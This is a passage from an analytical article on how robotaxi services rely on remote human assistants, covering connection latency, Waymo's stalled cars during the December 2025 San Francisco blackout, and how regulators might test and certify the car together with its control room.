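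Markey's report also raises concerns about latency, the delay on the connection. Waymo puts its typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The report cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. For a car that has already stopped, a quarter-second delay matters much less than whether anybody is free to answer and whether the answer is right.

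The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but in January a robotaxi passed a school bus after an agent wrongly told it that the signals were off. In his report, Markey asks whether that agent lacked an American driving licence, as Waymo's overseas staff may, or had a slow connection. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation, and the agent may simply have misread the scene.

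### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

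During a power outage in San Francisco, the first traffic signals went out around noon, and Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours, according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and answers began to take longer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had started returning cars to its depot at about 3 pm because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5:55 pm, it suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

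The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer in the affected area. Waymo at first withheld this number as confidential. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 of Waymo's cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

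The remaining stops caused the most visible disruption. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to SFCTA, robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing. A supervisor at the hearing contrasted that wait with a new state law that requires an answer within 30 seconds.

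Such a backlog can build when the whole fleet meets the same problem at once, even if staffing is ample on an average day. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 140 a minute. At a hypothetical 100 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At a hypothetical 160, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait more than four minutes. Stationary cars also block other cars, which may then send requests of their own.

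Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems partly right, since the software interpreted dark signals correctly. But the cars were designed to wait for permission in a place where waiting did harm, and that design is a property of the car.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, and Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo wouldn't say when it would have more staff available for emergencies.

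The second change removes a bottleneck, but it also removes a check by remote agents. If the agents almost always approved the car's plan, little is lost. If they sometimes caught mistakes, the cars now have to catch those themselves. Waymo hasn't published how often the agents said no. The change also helps only with power cuts. An earthquake or a flood would cause the whole fleet to send other kinds of requests at once, and might take down the mobile network that carries them.

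### Certifying the car together with its people

A description of a system that needs a person is incomplete unless it covers what the person does. The Level 3 regulation partly covers this through its 4-second and 10-second rules and its checks on whether the driver is awake. A robotaxi service relies on both the car and a staffed control room to drive safely, and the staff provide some of its competence in unusual situations. Nobody can tell how much they provide without figures on the cars' requests for help, which the companies don't publish.

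Waymo achieved its low crash rates with the staffing it had at the time. If the fleet doubled but the number of remote staff didn't, the system would no longer be the one that was assessed, even if the software stayed the same. California's list of changes that need new approval includes neither the size of the fleet nor the number of remote staff.

Reliance on remote staff may even affect a system's SAE level. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, as a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description. By that test, some of the cars in San Francisco fell short of Level 4, the level at which Waymo operates them.

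### Specifying and testing the help

Supporters of bounded certification reasonably answer that many safety-critical systems rely on occasional human help. Airliners have air traffic controllers, and hospital wards have a consultant on call. Relying on a controller doesn't mean a pilot can't fly. Such reliance is acceptable if the help has a defined job and the system stays safe when help doesn't come.

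Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, says it follows an industry best practice for remote assistance published in 2023 (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Under its safety requirements, the lorry's safety should not be affected if no specialist answers, whatever the reason. The lorry would pull off the motorway, for example. This is the company's own claim, but an assessor can check it.

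The assessor could disconnect the control room during a trial and see where the cars stop. To test whether a car rejects dangerous advice, staff could deliberately give wrong answers on a closed track, such as telling the car that a school bus with its stop arm out has no active signals. A simulated citywide blackout would show how long the queue of requests for help gets with the staff on shift. The safety case could then state a maximum number of cars per agent and a longest acceptable wait, and the operator would have to take cars off the road whenever it couldn't meet those limits.

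Remote staff work best as a fallback where the vehicle can wait safely for a reply. On a motorway with a hard shoulder, a late reply causes a delay. At a dark junction with a fire engine behind it, the car needs either a prompt reply or the ability to work out how to get out of the way by itself, and a rule that limits queues for remote help on normal days guarantees neither. An operator can prepare for the surges in requests that it foresees, but for others it would have to show that its cars can clear a junction without human help.
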